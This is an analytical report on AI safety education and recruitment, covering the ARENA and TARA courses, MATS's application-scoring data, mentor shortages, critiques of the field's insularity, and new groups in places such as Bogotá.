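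The course takes place at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), an office that also houses Apollo Research, BlueDot and several research fellowships. Participants eat lunch and dinner with people who work in the field, and at least two guest speakers visit each week. When ARENA asked participants for the most valuable thing they had gained, 18 mentioned technical skills and 12 mentioned personal connections. However, four people found the office so crowded that they had trouble concentrating. The accommodation was 40 minutes away, and several participants thought a shorter journey would have helped the group get to know each other. It also had no air conditioning during a series of heatwaves.

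### What the self-ratings show

Participants rated their skill in each subject from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert) before the first day and again on the last day. Staff had asked the ARENA 6.0 and 7.0 cohorts the same questions.

| | ARENA 6.0 (Sept–Oct 2025) | ARENA 7.0 (Jan–Feb 2026) | ARENA 8.0 (May–June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 3.7 to 6.1 | 3.7 to 7.0 | 3.7 to 6.3 |
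| Reinforcement learning | 3.2 to 5.8 | 4.0 to 7.0 | 3.0 to 6.0 |
| Evaluations | 4.2 to 7.0 | 4.5 to 7.9 | 3.7 to 7.3 |
| Estimated weeks to learn the material alone | 10.8 | 9.4 | 9.6 |

Participants' self-ratings rose by 2.5 to 3.5 points in nearly every subject, three times in a row, which is good evidence that people leave feeling much more capable. It is harder to tell how much more capable they are, because people who study a subject also discover how much of it they had never heard of. A participant who rates herself 4 at the start may realise by the end that she was really a 2. If she then rates herself 6, the survey records a gain of two points, although she would now call it four.

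Participants in ARENA 6.0 pointed out that people's first ratings of their own skills may be inaccurate, and the staff have since asked participants at the end of the course how accurate those ratings were. In ARENA 8.0, most thought their first rating had been about right, and two thought they had rated themselves too highly. A significant minority said they had underestimated themselves, which would make their recorded gains too large.

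The self-ratings are also a poor way to compare cohorts. ARENA 8.0 had more applicants than any earlier course and more participants with or studying for doctorates, yet its participants rated themselves lower at the start than the previous cohort did in reinforcement learning and evaluations. ARENA attributes this to academics from other fields being especially aware of what they don't know. That is plausible, but it means that a physicist and a software engineer who both rate themselves 3 may have quite different levels of skill.

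Narrow questions probably work better. When ARENA asked about building a PPO agent, a type of reinforcement-learning agent, the average rose from 2.9 to 7.6, a much larger gain than for the subject as a whole. Participants know what building such an agent means, and their understanding of the question doesn't change as they learn. They had also just built one, so the question favours the course.

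The result for evaluations deserves the most suspicion. Participants finished with a higher rating in evaluations than in interpretability or reinforcement learning. But they said the week's exercises gave them less immediate feedback on whether they were doing the work correctly, and some wanted to know what makes an evaluation good, including how to think about baselines and statistical significance. A pair building GPT-2 soon find out if they have made a mistake, whereas a flawed evaluation still produces a score that looks like any other, so the pair who wrote it may feel confident only because they have seen no sign of a problem. Exercises that ask participants to find the fault in a published evaluation, or to calculate whether one model's lead over another could be chance, would give them answers to check their work against.

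The ratings also do not show what similar people would have learned without ARENA. To address this, participants estimated how long they would have needed to learn the material alone, which came to 9.6 weeks. ARENA compares this with the five weeks of the course, but the estimate covers only the four taught subjects and not the project, so the fair comparison is with four weeks. That would make the course about 2.4 times as fast as studying alone. However, the participants had just finished a course they enjoyed, and few of them can have known how long it takes to learn reinforcement learning alone.

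Reporting on the second ARENA course in 2023, O'Rourke and McDougall wanted measures that did not rely on participants' self-reports, and proposed assessing each final project for understanding, originality, teamwork, clarity and code quality. Three years later, most of ARENA's evidence about learning still comes from surveys. A simple test would be to give participants a faulty program on the first day and a similar one on the last, and time how long they take to find each fault.

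### Structure, motivation and speed

One participant in ARENA 8.0 thought they could have learned the material almost as quickly alone. For them, the main benefit was that the course "provided the structure and motivation for it to actually happen". Others said similar things, and ARENA's staff treat this benefit as a reason to run more courses. TARA asked its first graduates how likely they would have been to complete the ARENA curriculum alone, and the average answer was 41.8 per cent. Nine of the 19 put their chances at 30 per cent or lower.

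If most people would give up before the end, how quickly they would have learned matters less. Organisers should then spend their money and attention on what keeps people attending, such as fixed hours, a partner who expects them, someone to answer questions, and a deadline for presenting a project. A new curriculum or a famous lecturer is less necessary.

They should also be willing to teach less. In the interpretability week of ARENA 8.0, some participants got through only about half of the material. Six of the 26 thought the course was too short, and mostly wanted time to review and organise what they had done and to catch up if they had fallen behind. If the main benefit of a course is structure rather than speed, it makes more sense to cut exercises or leave an afternoon empty each week than to make the lectures more efficient.

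Structure cannot replace everything a residential course offers. People can arrange a timetable and a partner in almost any city, but in most cities they cannot have lunch with thirty people who work in AI safety.

### Teaching on Saturdays

TARA, the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator, is for people who cannot leave a job, a degree or a family for several weeks. Its first course ran in Sydney and Melbourne from March to May 2025. Participants met in their own city every Saturday from 9.30 to 5 for 14 weeks. They had a one-hour lecture and did exercises in pairs, while a teaching assistant helped both groups by video from elsewhere. Between Saturdays they studied for an average of nearly three and a half hours a week.

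| | ARENA 8.0 | TARA, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Five weeks, full time, in London | 14 Saturdays in Sydney or Melbourne |
| Finished | 26 of 27 | 19 of 21 |
| Main subjects | Fundamentals, interpretability, reinforcement learning, evaluations | The same, without reinforcement learning |
| Project | One week | Three weeks, part time |
| Costs covered for participants | Travel, visas, housing and food, but no stipend | Teaching and a place to study |

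TARA spent A$18,880, or A$899 per participant. One more participant would have cost an estimated A$382, because the largest expenses were fixed. These figures understate the real cost, because the venues were free and the organisers were volunteers or paid from other grants, as they explained in a comment on *Widening AI safety's talent pipeline by meeting people where*. They still thought the format was 5 to 15 times cheaper than a residential fellowship. However, TARA covered about one day of ARENA's material each week and would have needed 25 weeks to teach all of it. It taught a little over half as many days as ARENA, which matters when comparing their prices.

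Both courses kept nearly everyone who started. To encourage people to stay, TARA's organisers asked each participant for a bond of A$150 and returned A$165 to those who attended at least ten Saturdays and completed a project. ARENA lost more people before the first day. Personal circumstances prevented eight of the 35 people selected for its eighth course from attending, and nine of the 34 selected for its seventh.

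ARENA can attract people from many countries, but they all have to be free for a month. The summer 2026 group was mostly doctoral students, other academics and people already in AI safety work or fellowships, and only one participant was working as a software engineer. In TARA's first cohort, 45 per cent were full-time professionals. Lucía, the invented tester from Medellín, would have had to take more than a month away from her job at the bank to attend ARENA, with no pay from the course. She could have kept working during a course like TARA, if anybody had run one in her city.

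The Saturday format has its own problems. Of the participants, 37 per cent thought 14 weeks was about right, 37 per cent found it a little too long, and 26 per cent wanted more. Some asked for reinforcement learning, which the course left out. TARA's organisers concluded that they had done too little to connect participants with researchers and help them find a next step. ARENA's participants get this support partly by working in the same building as researchers.

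TARA has grown quickly. Kyriacos (2026), in *Yanni Kyriacos's Quick takes*, reported that the course he founded had accepted about 75 people in six cities for its March to June 2026 round. For that round, TARA planned to give each teaching assistant about 26 participants in two cities, and it listed reinforcement learning among the subjects. Broeren (2026), in *Zac Broeren's Quick takes*, reported that the second round of 2026 was aimed at twelve cities, including Delhi, Bangalore and Hong Kong. TARA offered teachers A$80 an hour for about 13 hours a week. Over 14 weeks that comes to about A$14,600, or A$560 per participant if a teacher again looks after 26. Teaching alone would then cost more than half as much per person as the entire first course, though still very little compared with a month's housing in London.

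Broeren, who took the first course and now manages the programme, also reported that 9 of the 15 graduates from 2025 whom TARA had tracked (60 per cent) found a fellowship or an AI safety role within a year. There were 19 graduates in total, so the figure is 47 per cent if the other four found nothing. Either figure is encouraging for a course held on Saturdays, but some of these graduates would have found a place without it.

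### How the curriculum changed, and who reuses it

In 2023 O'Rourke and McDougall's course, ARENA, lasted six weeks. After 5 days of basics, it had 8 days on interpretability, 7 on reinforcement learning and 4 on training large models across many computers, but no week on evaluations. Participants gave the material on large-scale training low ratings for structure and complained that the exercises relied on existing software that hid the details they wanted to understand. O'Rourke and McDougall decided to break up that chapter and move the essential parts elsewhere. They also thought that interpretability took up too much of the course, and that it was popular with new researchers partly because there was so much teaching material on it.

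By 2026 interpretability, reinforcement learning and evaluations each had a week. Early that year, ARENA's staff made their largest addition so far, including a new chapter on why models misbehave and how they reason, and exercises on AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. The reinforcement learning week gained material on training models on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematical problems.

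The course has continued to change. ARENA (2026) scheduled a ninth course for 5 October to 6 November, with about 30 participants, so its results are not yet available. Its list of topics leaves out deep Q-learning, an older method of training agents, although participants in the eighth course reported one of their largest gains in it. Dropping it is probably right, because a large gain shows that the course taught the topic well but doesn't show that participants need it. Keeping up with the field takes a lot of work, and ARENA hoped to hire someone in 2026 to write material full time.

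ARENA adapted much of its original curriculum from a reading course by the researcher Jacob Hilton and a bootcamp run by Redwood Research, a safety organisation. It also published its own exercises. By late 2023, ML4Good, which runs short courses, had asked to use some of them, and more than 2,800 people had visited ARENA's website. Neel Nanda used the exercises to train a group of 15 MATS fellows, 6 of whom named them among their three most helpful resources. ARENA has since moved all its material to a single site, intended for people studying alone and for other programmes.

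TARA saved a lot of preparation time by reusing the ARENA curriculum. Its organisers announced the first course about seven weeks before it began, which they could hardly have done if they had needed to write 11 weeks of exercises. They still had to choose what to leave out, and afterwards they wanted to remove the least useful problems and say how long each should take. Teaching is harder to copy than exercises. TARA requires its teaching assistants to have completed most or all of the ARENA curriculum, so every course that uses the material also trains some of the people who could teach the next one.

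The worry that public evaluation tools help developers build more capable AI applies to teaching material too. O'Rourke and McDougall gave it as one reason for not adding several new topics to their next course. ARENA's main safeguard is selecting participants who are likely to work on safety, but anyone can use the exercises online.

### What to teach when an agent can write the code

A coding agent can produce a working copy of GPT-2 in a few minutes. The exercise of building one at ARENA still has a point, because its purpose is to teach participants, but course designers now have to ask which parts of it are still worth a participant's time.

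Ways of working with coding agents were among the topics that ARENA 8.0 participants most often asked staff to add. In its announcement for the ninth course, ARENA still promises to show people how to use GPT-3 and GPT-4 to streamline their learning, although those models are several generations old. LASR Labs, which runs a 13-week research programme in London, has updated its description faster. Its call for summer 2026 listed an interest in developing research judgement among the reasons to apply. For the programme starting in January 2027, it added an interest in "augmented/automated research skills".

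Remembering a programming library's commands and writing routine code quickly are probably worth less than they were. Checking that code does what its author thinks it does is worth more. For example, an agent could also make the attention mistake in GPT-2, which gives very good training results. Someone who had only ever asked for the code might be pleased with those results, while someone who had once built the model by hand would be suspicious and know where to look.

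A reasonable design would keep the core exercises free of agents, then allow them in the project week, when participants have their own question and too little time. Between the core exercises and the project, a teacher could give each pair an evaluation written by an agent, with a few errors left in for them to find. This would also partly fix the weakness of the evaluations week. Pairs need a rule about agents in any case, because if one partner hands the problem to an agent, the other has nobody to work with.

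This argument rests on how the exercises work, and no AI safety course seems to have tested it. Agents could become so good at checking each other's code that building a model by hand is no longer worth a day. They might also become such good tutors that people need courses less. ARENA's surveys do not show this yet. The estimated time to learn interpretability on one's own fell from 3.5 weeks in autumn 2025 to 2.4 in summer 2026, but the estimate for the fundamentals, where an AI tutor should be most useful, fell from 2.5 weeks to 1.6 and then rose to 2.6.

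## Choosing participants and finding them mentors

For summer 2026, about 570 people applied to ARENA's course and about 2,200 to the MATS research fellowship. Each programme accepted 5% to 6% of applicants. The organisers had to use a form, a few tests and sometimes an interview to judge who would become a good researcher. MATS also had to find each fellow an experienced researcher to work with.

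### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

The most detailed account of the process is an analysis, dated 10 May 2026, of MATS application records. It names no author and is not on MATS's website, but whoever wrote it had access to applicants' records and mentors' ratings. References to an instruction file for Claude suggest that a coding agent did some of the work. The text contradicts the tables in several places, and the figures below follow the tables. MATS's programme page, *Summer 2026*, confirms the 120 fellows, the 100 mentors and the several rounds of assessment, but does not give the number of applicants or mention a language model grading them.

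MATS previously let each stream (its term for a group of mentors) review most of its own applicants. For summer 2026, it first assessed all applicants centrally.

1. Applicants described their background, experience and motivation, and chose tracks such as empirical research or policy. A language model screened out those who clearly fell below a minimum standard.
2. A language model graded the remaining applications against a rubric, a list of qualities with marks for each. About 600 people went on to the mentors.
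3. Applicants chose particular streams. Mentors reviewed them, often with interviews or work tests, and ranked the ones they wanted. MATS made about 120 offers and put about 63 people on a waiting list.

The figure of 600 is approximate. The tables list 791 people at the third stage for empirical research alone, partly because MATS added more than 100 applicants whose scores had been too low.

For empirical research, the rubric produced a score from 0 to 4. Research skills made up 50 per cent of it, technical execution 35 per cent and soft skills 15 per cent. Technical execution was 50 per cent machine-learning engineering, 30 per cent software engineering and 20 per cent mathematics. MATS multiplied the mark for research skills by 0.85 if the applicant's experience was in a field adjacent to the streams they wanted, and by 0.6 if it was in a distant one.

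Suppose Lucía, the invented software tester from Medellín, gets 2 for research skills in an adjacent field, 1 for machine-learning engineering, 3 for software, 2 for mathematics and 3 for soft skills. Her research mark falls to 1.7, her technical mark is 1.8, and her total is 1.93. The applicants who reached the mentors averaged about 2.5. A perfect mark for software would add only 0.1 to her total, while directly relevant research experience would add 0.15. The rubric favours people who have already done research close to what the mentors do.

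The scores did reflect what mentors wanted. In MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, the part of the analysis that covers the rubric, at least one stream ranked 29 per cent of applicants in the top fifth by score and 1 per cent of those in the bottom fifth. (The text puts the chance for the top tenth at 60 to 70 per cent, which is impossible if the top fifth averaged 29.) Across the whole empirical pool, a randomly chosen applicant whom mentors ranked had a higher score than one they did not rank 82 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. However, part of that figure comes from the rubric's own screening, because mentors never saw most of the low scorers and so could not rank them. Among applicants the mentors did see, the figure was 68 per cent.

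Many streams also tested research taste, the ability to tell which research directions are promising, by asking applicants to assess an imaginary project. According to MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, mentors ranked 26 of the 55 people in the highest grade and 6 of the 50 in the lowest. The 24 people MATS flagged for misusing AI tools averaged 64.2 marks, almost the same as the highest grade's 64.4, but mentors ranked only 3 of them. A written test done at home can no longer distinguish an excellent applicant from one with a good chatbot unless somebody checks how the applicant produced the answer.

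### How ARENA chose its participants

ARENA 8.0 took applications from 24 February to 8 March. A coding test followed, then five days of interviews in April. Applicants heard the result on 15 April, about six weeks before the course started.

ARENA's report gives two figures for how many of its 571 applicants were accepted. The summary lists 30 offers, an acceptance rate of 5.3 per cent, but a later section lists 35 people selected, or 6.1 per cent. Only the second figure fits the 27 who started the course, because 8 of those selected could not attend. ARENA may have made 30 offers and then five more as people withdrew, but it does not explain the difference.

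### What the applications predicted

MATS gave applicants to the three cohorts before summer 2026 a standard coding test from CodeSignal. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares the scores with whether applicants were admitted and with the ratings mentors later gave the fellows. *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* does the same for the application as a whole.

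| Cohort | How often an accepted applicant outscored a rejected one on the coding test | Correlation between coding test and mentors' ratings | Variance in ratings explained by the whole application |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 71% | −0.11 | 8% |
| 8.0 | 70% | −0.18 | 34% |
| 9.0 | 78% | +0.02 | 26% |

Applicants who did well on the coding test were more likely to get in, but mentors did not rate them more highly afterwards. Each correlation between test scores and mentor ratings comes from only 57 to 71 fellows and is imprecise. The combined correlation is about −0.09, with a 95 per cent interval from roughly −0.23 to 0.05, so the test was of almost no use for predicting which admitted fellows mentors would rate highly.

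The whole application did better, explaining "at most ~25%" of the variance in ratings according to the analysis's summary, although two of the three figures in its own table are higher. The 26 per cent for the latest cohort corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5, since variance explained is the square of the correlation, but it improves predictions only modestly. If guessing the average rating for every fellow were typically wrong by one point, predicting from the whole application would typically be wrong by √(1 − 0.26), or 0.86 points.

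Even the 26 per cent figure may overstate how well applications predict fellows' ratings. The model for the latest cohort used about seven features to explain the ratings of 55 fellows. Seven features unrelated to the ratings would appear to explain about 13 per cent of the variance by chance (7 divided by 54). With no reported correction for this, half of the 26 per cent could be due to chance.

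The ratings are also rough. Mentors scored each fellow on skill in the subject, carrying out research, knowledge of AI safety and alignment with the programme's mission, but a single overall impression accounts for 60 to 70 per cent of the variation in the four scores. Fellows also had different mentors and projects, and no application form can predict whether a project will be a dead end.

According to the analysis, MATS can hope to identify people who are unlikely to do well, but ranking applicants within the top fifth is largely guesswork. This seems right. Mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts, even when MATS began to review some applications centrally. Mentors may compare fellows with others they have known, so steady ratings could hide some improvement. Still, a programme that has removed the weakest applicants will probably gain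 little by adding another round of tests.

### Why a test looks worse among the people it admitted

MATS has ratings only for people it accepted, so its data understate how well a test predicts performance among all applicants. Suppose a test has a correlation of 0.5 with later performance among all applicants, and a programme admits the 10 per cent with the highest scores. The scores of those admitted have only 41 per cent of the original spread. If ρ is the correlation among all applicants and *k* is the remaining share of the spread, the correlation among those admitted is ρ*k*/√(1 − ρ² + ρ²*k*²), which here is 0.23. The test explains 25 per cent of the variance in performance among all applicants but seems to explain only 5 per cent among those admitted.

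This cannot by itself reduce a useful test's correlation to zero, but selecting on several qualities at once can. Suppose a programme gives up to 10 points each for coding and research experience, both matter equally, and the pass mark is a total of 15. One fellow gets in with 10 for coding and 5 for research, and another with 5 for coding and 10 for research. They do equally well, so comparing them would suggest that coding makes no difference.

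Something like this may have happened at MATS. In all three cohorts, fellows with higher coding scores received somewhat lower ratings for alignment with the mission, as one would expect if reviewers had overlooked weaker motivation in strong programmers. The samples are small, and other explanations are possible.

The results show that the test should not decide between applicants who are otherwise good enough, but not that MATS could admit people who cannot program. The analysis recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. MATS still uses a coding assessment of three to five hours for some empirical applicants to its winter 2027 programme. That is defensible as a minimum standard, but it is a lot to ask of people if MATS then ranks them by the result.

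The best evidence would come from admitting people whom the tests would have rejected. *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* describes a small step in this direction by MATS, which sent 14 applicants with low rubric scores to mentors because they had done very well on the coding test. Mentors ranked five of them, and none of the 14 lowest scorers who had advanced in the normal way. The coding test may find people the rubric misses, although the rankings measure whom mentors want to work with rather than how well those people perform. The organisers of one effective altruism fellowship went further and admitted everyone they interviewed, having found no evidence in two years that their interview rankings predicted how engaged people would be. MATS could reserve ten places in each cohort for a lottery among applicants above a low pass mark, without telling mentors who had won one.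 After three or four cohorts, it would know much more about how well its tests predict performance.

### Why mentors are scarce

Fellows at MATS can expect at least an hour a week with a mentor. For 120 fellows, that takes at least 120 hours a week of experienced researchers' time, plus the time they spend reading drafts, answering messages and reviewing applications. Some mentors spend two or three hours a week with each fellow.

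Newcomers need that time because much of research is hard to learn from exercises. A junior researcher may know how to run an experiment but not whether it is worth running, how large the project should be or when to abandon it. John Teichman, who carried out MATS's 23 interviews in late 2025, found that employers regarded this judgement as perhaps the most important skill and the hardest to find. Organisations short of supervisors want recruits who already have it, and feel they cannot risk hiring the wrong person.

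This makes sense for each employer but is bad for the field, because juniors become independent by working under supervision. Fellowships partly solve the problem by paying for the supervision and letting employers watch somebody work. Teichman's interviewees disagreed about how long they needed to watch. Some said three months was too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well only under close direction. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them see four or five times as many people but produce little research. An easier improvement would be for every mentor to fill in the same structured report on a fellow's judgement, speed, communication and independence. Ordinary academic references are of little use to employers, because referees tend to call every student brilliant.

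Programmes seem to be limited by more than the number of people willing to mentor. MATS accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022 but only 27 per cent of those who applied for winter 2026. In an earlier round, 12 advisers reviewed mentors' experience and proposed projects, a process MATS calls a "chain of trust". Some of the rejected mentors were probably too inexperienced, but others may have been good enough for a programme with more money and space. SPAR, a part-time remote programme that pays no stipend, accepted about 300 people in one round, roughly three times as many as MATS. A MATS staff member would bet that the average SPAR participant's research is much less valuable, but acknowledged that the two groups are hard to compare.

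Programmes can also reduce mentors' workload. MATS employs research managers, who meet most fellows weekly, help with stalled projects and keep track of deadlines. According to 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), research managers are hard to find, partly because most newcomers want to do research themselves, but a good research manager often doesn't need to be a great researcher. Project managers and executive coaches can do the job well. They can help a fellow plan the next fortnight, but someone else still has to judge whether the research idea is good.

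Recruiting experienced people from other fields could help, but they also have trouble entering AI safety. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports on 13 professionals with an average of 15 years' experience, who described the move as the most complicated career change they had made. An organisation short of senior staff could probably gain more by making it easier for them to enter than by running another junior fellowship.

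### What automated research does to junior roles

MATS divides researchers into three types. Connectors develop new lines of research, Iterators advance them through experiments, and Amplifiers manage people and projects. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, based on 31 interviews MATS conducted in 2024, found that the large AI companies mainly wanted experienced Iterators to work through a backlog of experiments. In late 2025, employers still wanted Iterators, but most of the technical organisations Teichman spoke to expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems took over more of the experimental work.

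In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Ryan Kidd, who leads MATS, discussed how coding agents are lowering the engineering barrier. Agents do the part of the work that juniors find hard, but employers told Teichman that the benefit goes mainly to senior engineers. A senior engineer notices when an agent has designed a program badly and corrects it, whereas a junior often accepts the code, and the team later has to rewrite it. The two accounts are compatible because agents make it easier to produce an experiment but not to know whether the result means anything, which is the skill employers pay for.

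If junior researchers are no longer hired to run routine experiments, they will lose the practice through which people used to learn judgement. Fellowships would then have to teach judgement deliberately, with less help from employers. They should also select applicants by asking them to find the errors in an AI agent's work, which would be a better test than writing code quickly and is also a useful course exercise.

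Nobody knows how fast this will happen. When a reader asked how well the 2024 predictions had held up, MATS replied that it had not formally checked. Agents may also take over some supervision, such as reviewing code or suggesting papers, which would let each mentor supervise more people. The mentor shortage could then ease while the number of junior jobs falls.

### Selecting for commitment

ARENA selects applicants first for how likely they are to work on AI safety rather than general AI development, and second for technical ability. The skills it teaches are useful in both kinds of work, so a course that admitted the best programmers regardless of their plans might mostly train staff for companies making AI more capable. ARENA also advertises in a few chosen places, such as the 80,000 Hours job board and established AI safety channels, so that most applicants already know the field.

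This argument is strong for technical courses, but commitment does not determine where participants later work. A commenter on the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* worried that the programme's choice of mentors and fellows was producing a group unusually keen to join the large AI companies. Some of those jobs are in safety teams, but others are harder to classify.

Selecting only committed people may also reduce a programme's counterfactual effect. People with the right skills but only a mild interest are less likely to enter the field without help, though they are also more likely to leave it. Admitting a few of them is therefore riskier but could have a larger effect.

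Commitment is hard to measure. MATS asked applicants for summer 2026 to put a list of AI risks in order, then scored their answers from 0 to 100 on how closely they matched a reference order. MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* shows that mentors ranked 15.1 per cent of applicants who scored in the top fifth and 3.8 per cent of those in the bottom fifth. The number of kinds of AI safety activity that applicants had taken part in barely predicted whether mentors ranked them. The analysis recommends keeping the ordering question as an effective screen that takes little effort.

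But asking applicants to rank risks tests whether they agree with the expected order rather than how committed they are. Someone who has spent ten years exposing biased algorithms is plainly committed to preventing harm from AI, and their work counts as AI safety on the definition that Harding and Kirk-Giannini discuss. They could still lose marks for ranking the risks in an unusual order, while an ambitious applicant with no particular concern about AI can work out the expected order from public writing. Work that took effort is a better sign of commitment, and the same analysis suggests asking applicants what they have built, published or contributed.

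### The charge that the field reproduces one outlook

Shazeda Ahmed, who researches technology and society, has made the fullest version of this charge with four colleagues. She presented the work at a seminar of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). They treat AI safety as an epistemic culture, meaning a group with its own values and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. In their account, people interested in effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good), longtermism (which gives great weight to the distant future) and the study of threats to humanity's existence have merged into one community.

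Ahmed and her colleagues examined four places where this community recruits people and produces knowledge:

- online forums and career advice
- forecasts of AI progress
- AI safety research
- prize competitions

Ahmed's group argues that these activities support one another. They imagine a computer science student who joins a reading group, follows the forums and chooses a career to reduce AI risk. The student takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers posted on the same forums. The people who taught the student what to worry about now also supply the research that seems to confirm those worries. Members carry their assumptions into companies, universities and government, and Ahmed's group argues that outsiders need to understand the culture to judge its claims.

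The study describes how the community works but does not measure how much a course or fellowship changes anyone's opinions, and people who join may already have agreed with one another. But MATS's records fit part of the argument. Of the kinds of reference an applicant can have, one from an AI safety organisation best predicted that mentors would rank them. Mentors trusted by advisers choose fellows recommended by the mentors' colleagues, and some of those fellows later become mentors.

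Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* also describes the field's financial and personal ties. MATS and ARENA both depend on a small group of donors with ties to effective altruism. The largest, Coefficient Giving, also funds Transformer. Many researchers in London and the San Francisco Bay Area live with, date or used to work with people at the organisations they assess or apply to for money. The article quotes researchers who studied claims that AI systems scheme, or secretly pursue their own aims. They warned that most of the papers came from a small set of overlapping authors who were already convinced of the danger. Academics who study language have also complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability reinvent existing methods.

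People in the field reply that closeness saves time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for his team, said it was much easier to take someone he knew than "a random person from the internet". Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research said that even a fast conference takes about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time in AI. Some of the closeness is also left over from the years when few academics took the subject seriously. Both points explain the habit better than they justify it, because people who share a wrong assumption won't discover the mistake by making quick decisions among themselves.

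The AI safety community no longer controls the subject, since most of the recent growth in safety papers came from researchers with no visible link to the specialised organisations. ARENA 8.0 included people trained in epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics, and MATS reported in January 2026 that about half of its fellows come from outside the United States. This variety helps, but a physicist and an epidemiologist who found the course through the same job board may hold the same views about AI. A network analysis of more than 6,000 papers found few and fragile connections between researchers in AI safety and those in AI ethics, which concentrates on present harms.

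The case for commitment and the charge of insularity conflict less than they seem to, because a programme can require applicants to want to prevent harm from AI without dictating which harm they put first. It could ask each applicant to defend a ranking of risks and mark the quality of the reasoning, with one reader from outside the field. It could also invite some mentors who think the usual priorities are mistaken. This would take more staff time than an automatic score and would admit a few people whose later work has little to do with the programme's aims, but MATS already accepts much larger errors when it ranks the top fifth of its applicants.

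## Starting groups outside the main research centres

ARENA pays for its participants' flights, visa fees and housing in London. A programmer in Lagos or Bogotá who wins a place still needs a British visa and a month's leave from work. Many others never apply because they have never met anyone who works in AI safety. Field-builders have begun to start groups in such cities, though most of the evidence on how well these groups work comes from their organisers.

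### Obstacles for a newcomer in Lagos or Bogotá

Nigerians and Colombians need a visa to enter either Britain or the United States, and can be refused one after months of applications. Holding a programme elsewhere helps only some of them. Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* presents a three-month programme in Cape Town partly as an option for researchers who face strict visa rules in other countries. Foreign fellows still need a visitor visa for South Africa, and according to the notice for the *Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, the programme offers help with extensions but no sponsorship.

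Money affects people's choices even when a programme is free. In 2023 a Brazilian field-builder who worked on a camp for talented university students wrote that young people in poorer countries more often help to pay their family's bills and feel they will get few chances to succeed. They are therefore less able to interrupt a career for something unstable. A three-month fellowship with no job at the end is much riskier for them than for a graduate whose parents can support her.

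Time differences are easier to manage if newcomers look for help in a nearby time zone. Lagos is never more than an hour ahead of London, and Bogotá is only two or three hours ahead of San Francisco. Someone in Lagos with a mentor in California, however, has to meet in the evening.

Language causes problems before a course begins. Maia Levy Daniel of the Trust and Safety Foundation said in Brookings' *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025) that Spanish has no perfect translation for "AI safety". The usual word, *seguridad*, also means security, so an organiser in Bogotá has to explain in every advertisement that the event is not about protecting computers from hackers. Most of the teaching is then in English. ML4Good taught all its spring 2026 residential camps in English, including the two in South Africa.

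The lack of local employers and mentors is the hardest obstacle to remove. In most cities nobody can supervise a newcomer's first research, and people who learn anyway have to find remote work or move away.

### What open tools and models change

In an essay for Brookings, a research institute in Washington, Grace Chege examined what open access to AI can do for safety researchers in Africa. Chege is part of the ILINA Program, which supports these researchers. Open models let outsiders test and modify a system, for example by training it further to behave more safely. A researcher in Nairobi can do this without working for the company that built the model. She can also use the same free software as researchers in London, such as Inspect and TransformerLens.

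Chege counts many kinds of sharing as open access, from publishing a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) to letting people send it questions over the internet. A newcomer who downloads the weights can keep them, but she needs suitable hardware to run them. If she pays for access over the internet, a cheap laptop is enough, but the company can raise the price, refuse her or withdraw the model. Sienka Dounia, an African alignment researcher, told Chege in an interview that he met scepticism when he asked for access to models.

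Few African programmers own a graphics processor (GPU), the chip that runs most AI models. Chege cites a study of data scientists on Zindi, a platform for data-science competitions, in which 1 per cent had a GPU on their own premises and 4 per cent paid to use one over the internet. The remaining 95 per cent worked on ordinary laptops or used free services with awkward limits. Sub-Saharan African countries also average 87 blackouts a year, so anyone running a long experiment at home needs to save its progress often.

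These limits rule out training large models, but not all useful research. Researchers can run evaluations on models hosted on someone else's computers and do much interpretability work in free online notebooks. Chege also suggests that African researchers form networks and share computing power. The UCT AI Initiative, at the University of Cape Town, reported on the first workshop of an African Compute Initiative in June 2026, so shared hardware is still mostly a plan.

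Open-source tools do not help researchers get visas or pay their rent. Chege writes that funding for AI in Africa goes mainly to uses in health, farming and education. She advises safety researchers to apply for some of it by showing how an unsafe system would damage those projects. For instance, they could offer to test whether a tutoring program gives pupils false information. This is sensible advice, although a group that follows it may end up choosing its research topics to suit the funder.

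### A weekend in Bogotá

Apart Research, which runs AI safety hackathons, held one in 2026 for Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. People could take part online or at 17 physical hubs, and teams had 48 hours to write a report of four to eight pages. A political scientist with a full-time job organised the Bogotá hub. He had never attended a hackathon or done AI safety research, and he began preparing six weeks before the event.

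He recruited in the evenings and at weekends, spent about $177 on LinkedIn advertisements, and received 179 applications. On the Friday, 33 people came to a large rented house. Of the 13 who had filled in a survey beforehand, 2 had published research on AI safety and 9 had at most taken a course or done some reading on it. Lucía, the invented software tester from Medellín, could have come by bus, slept at the house and asked for help with the fare.

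Six speakers gave talks on subjects that included autonomous weapons and Colombian AI regulation. The talks took place around lunchtime so that teams lost little working time. The speakers also served as mentors, and three more people helped online from Europe. A Colombian research engineer at OpenAI gave the closing talk by video. The organiser had overlooked a national election on the final day, a Sunday. Even so, 24 people were still working that day, about 15 presented their projects in the evening, and 12 stayed until five in the morning to finish. Of the 33, 25 submitted a report.

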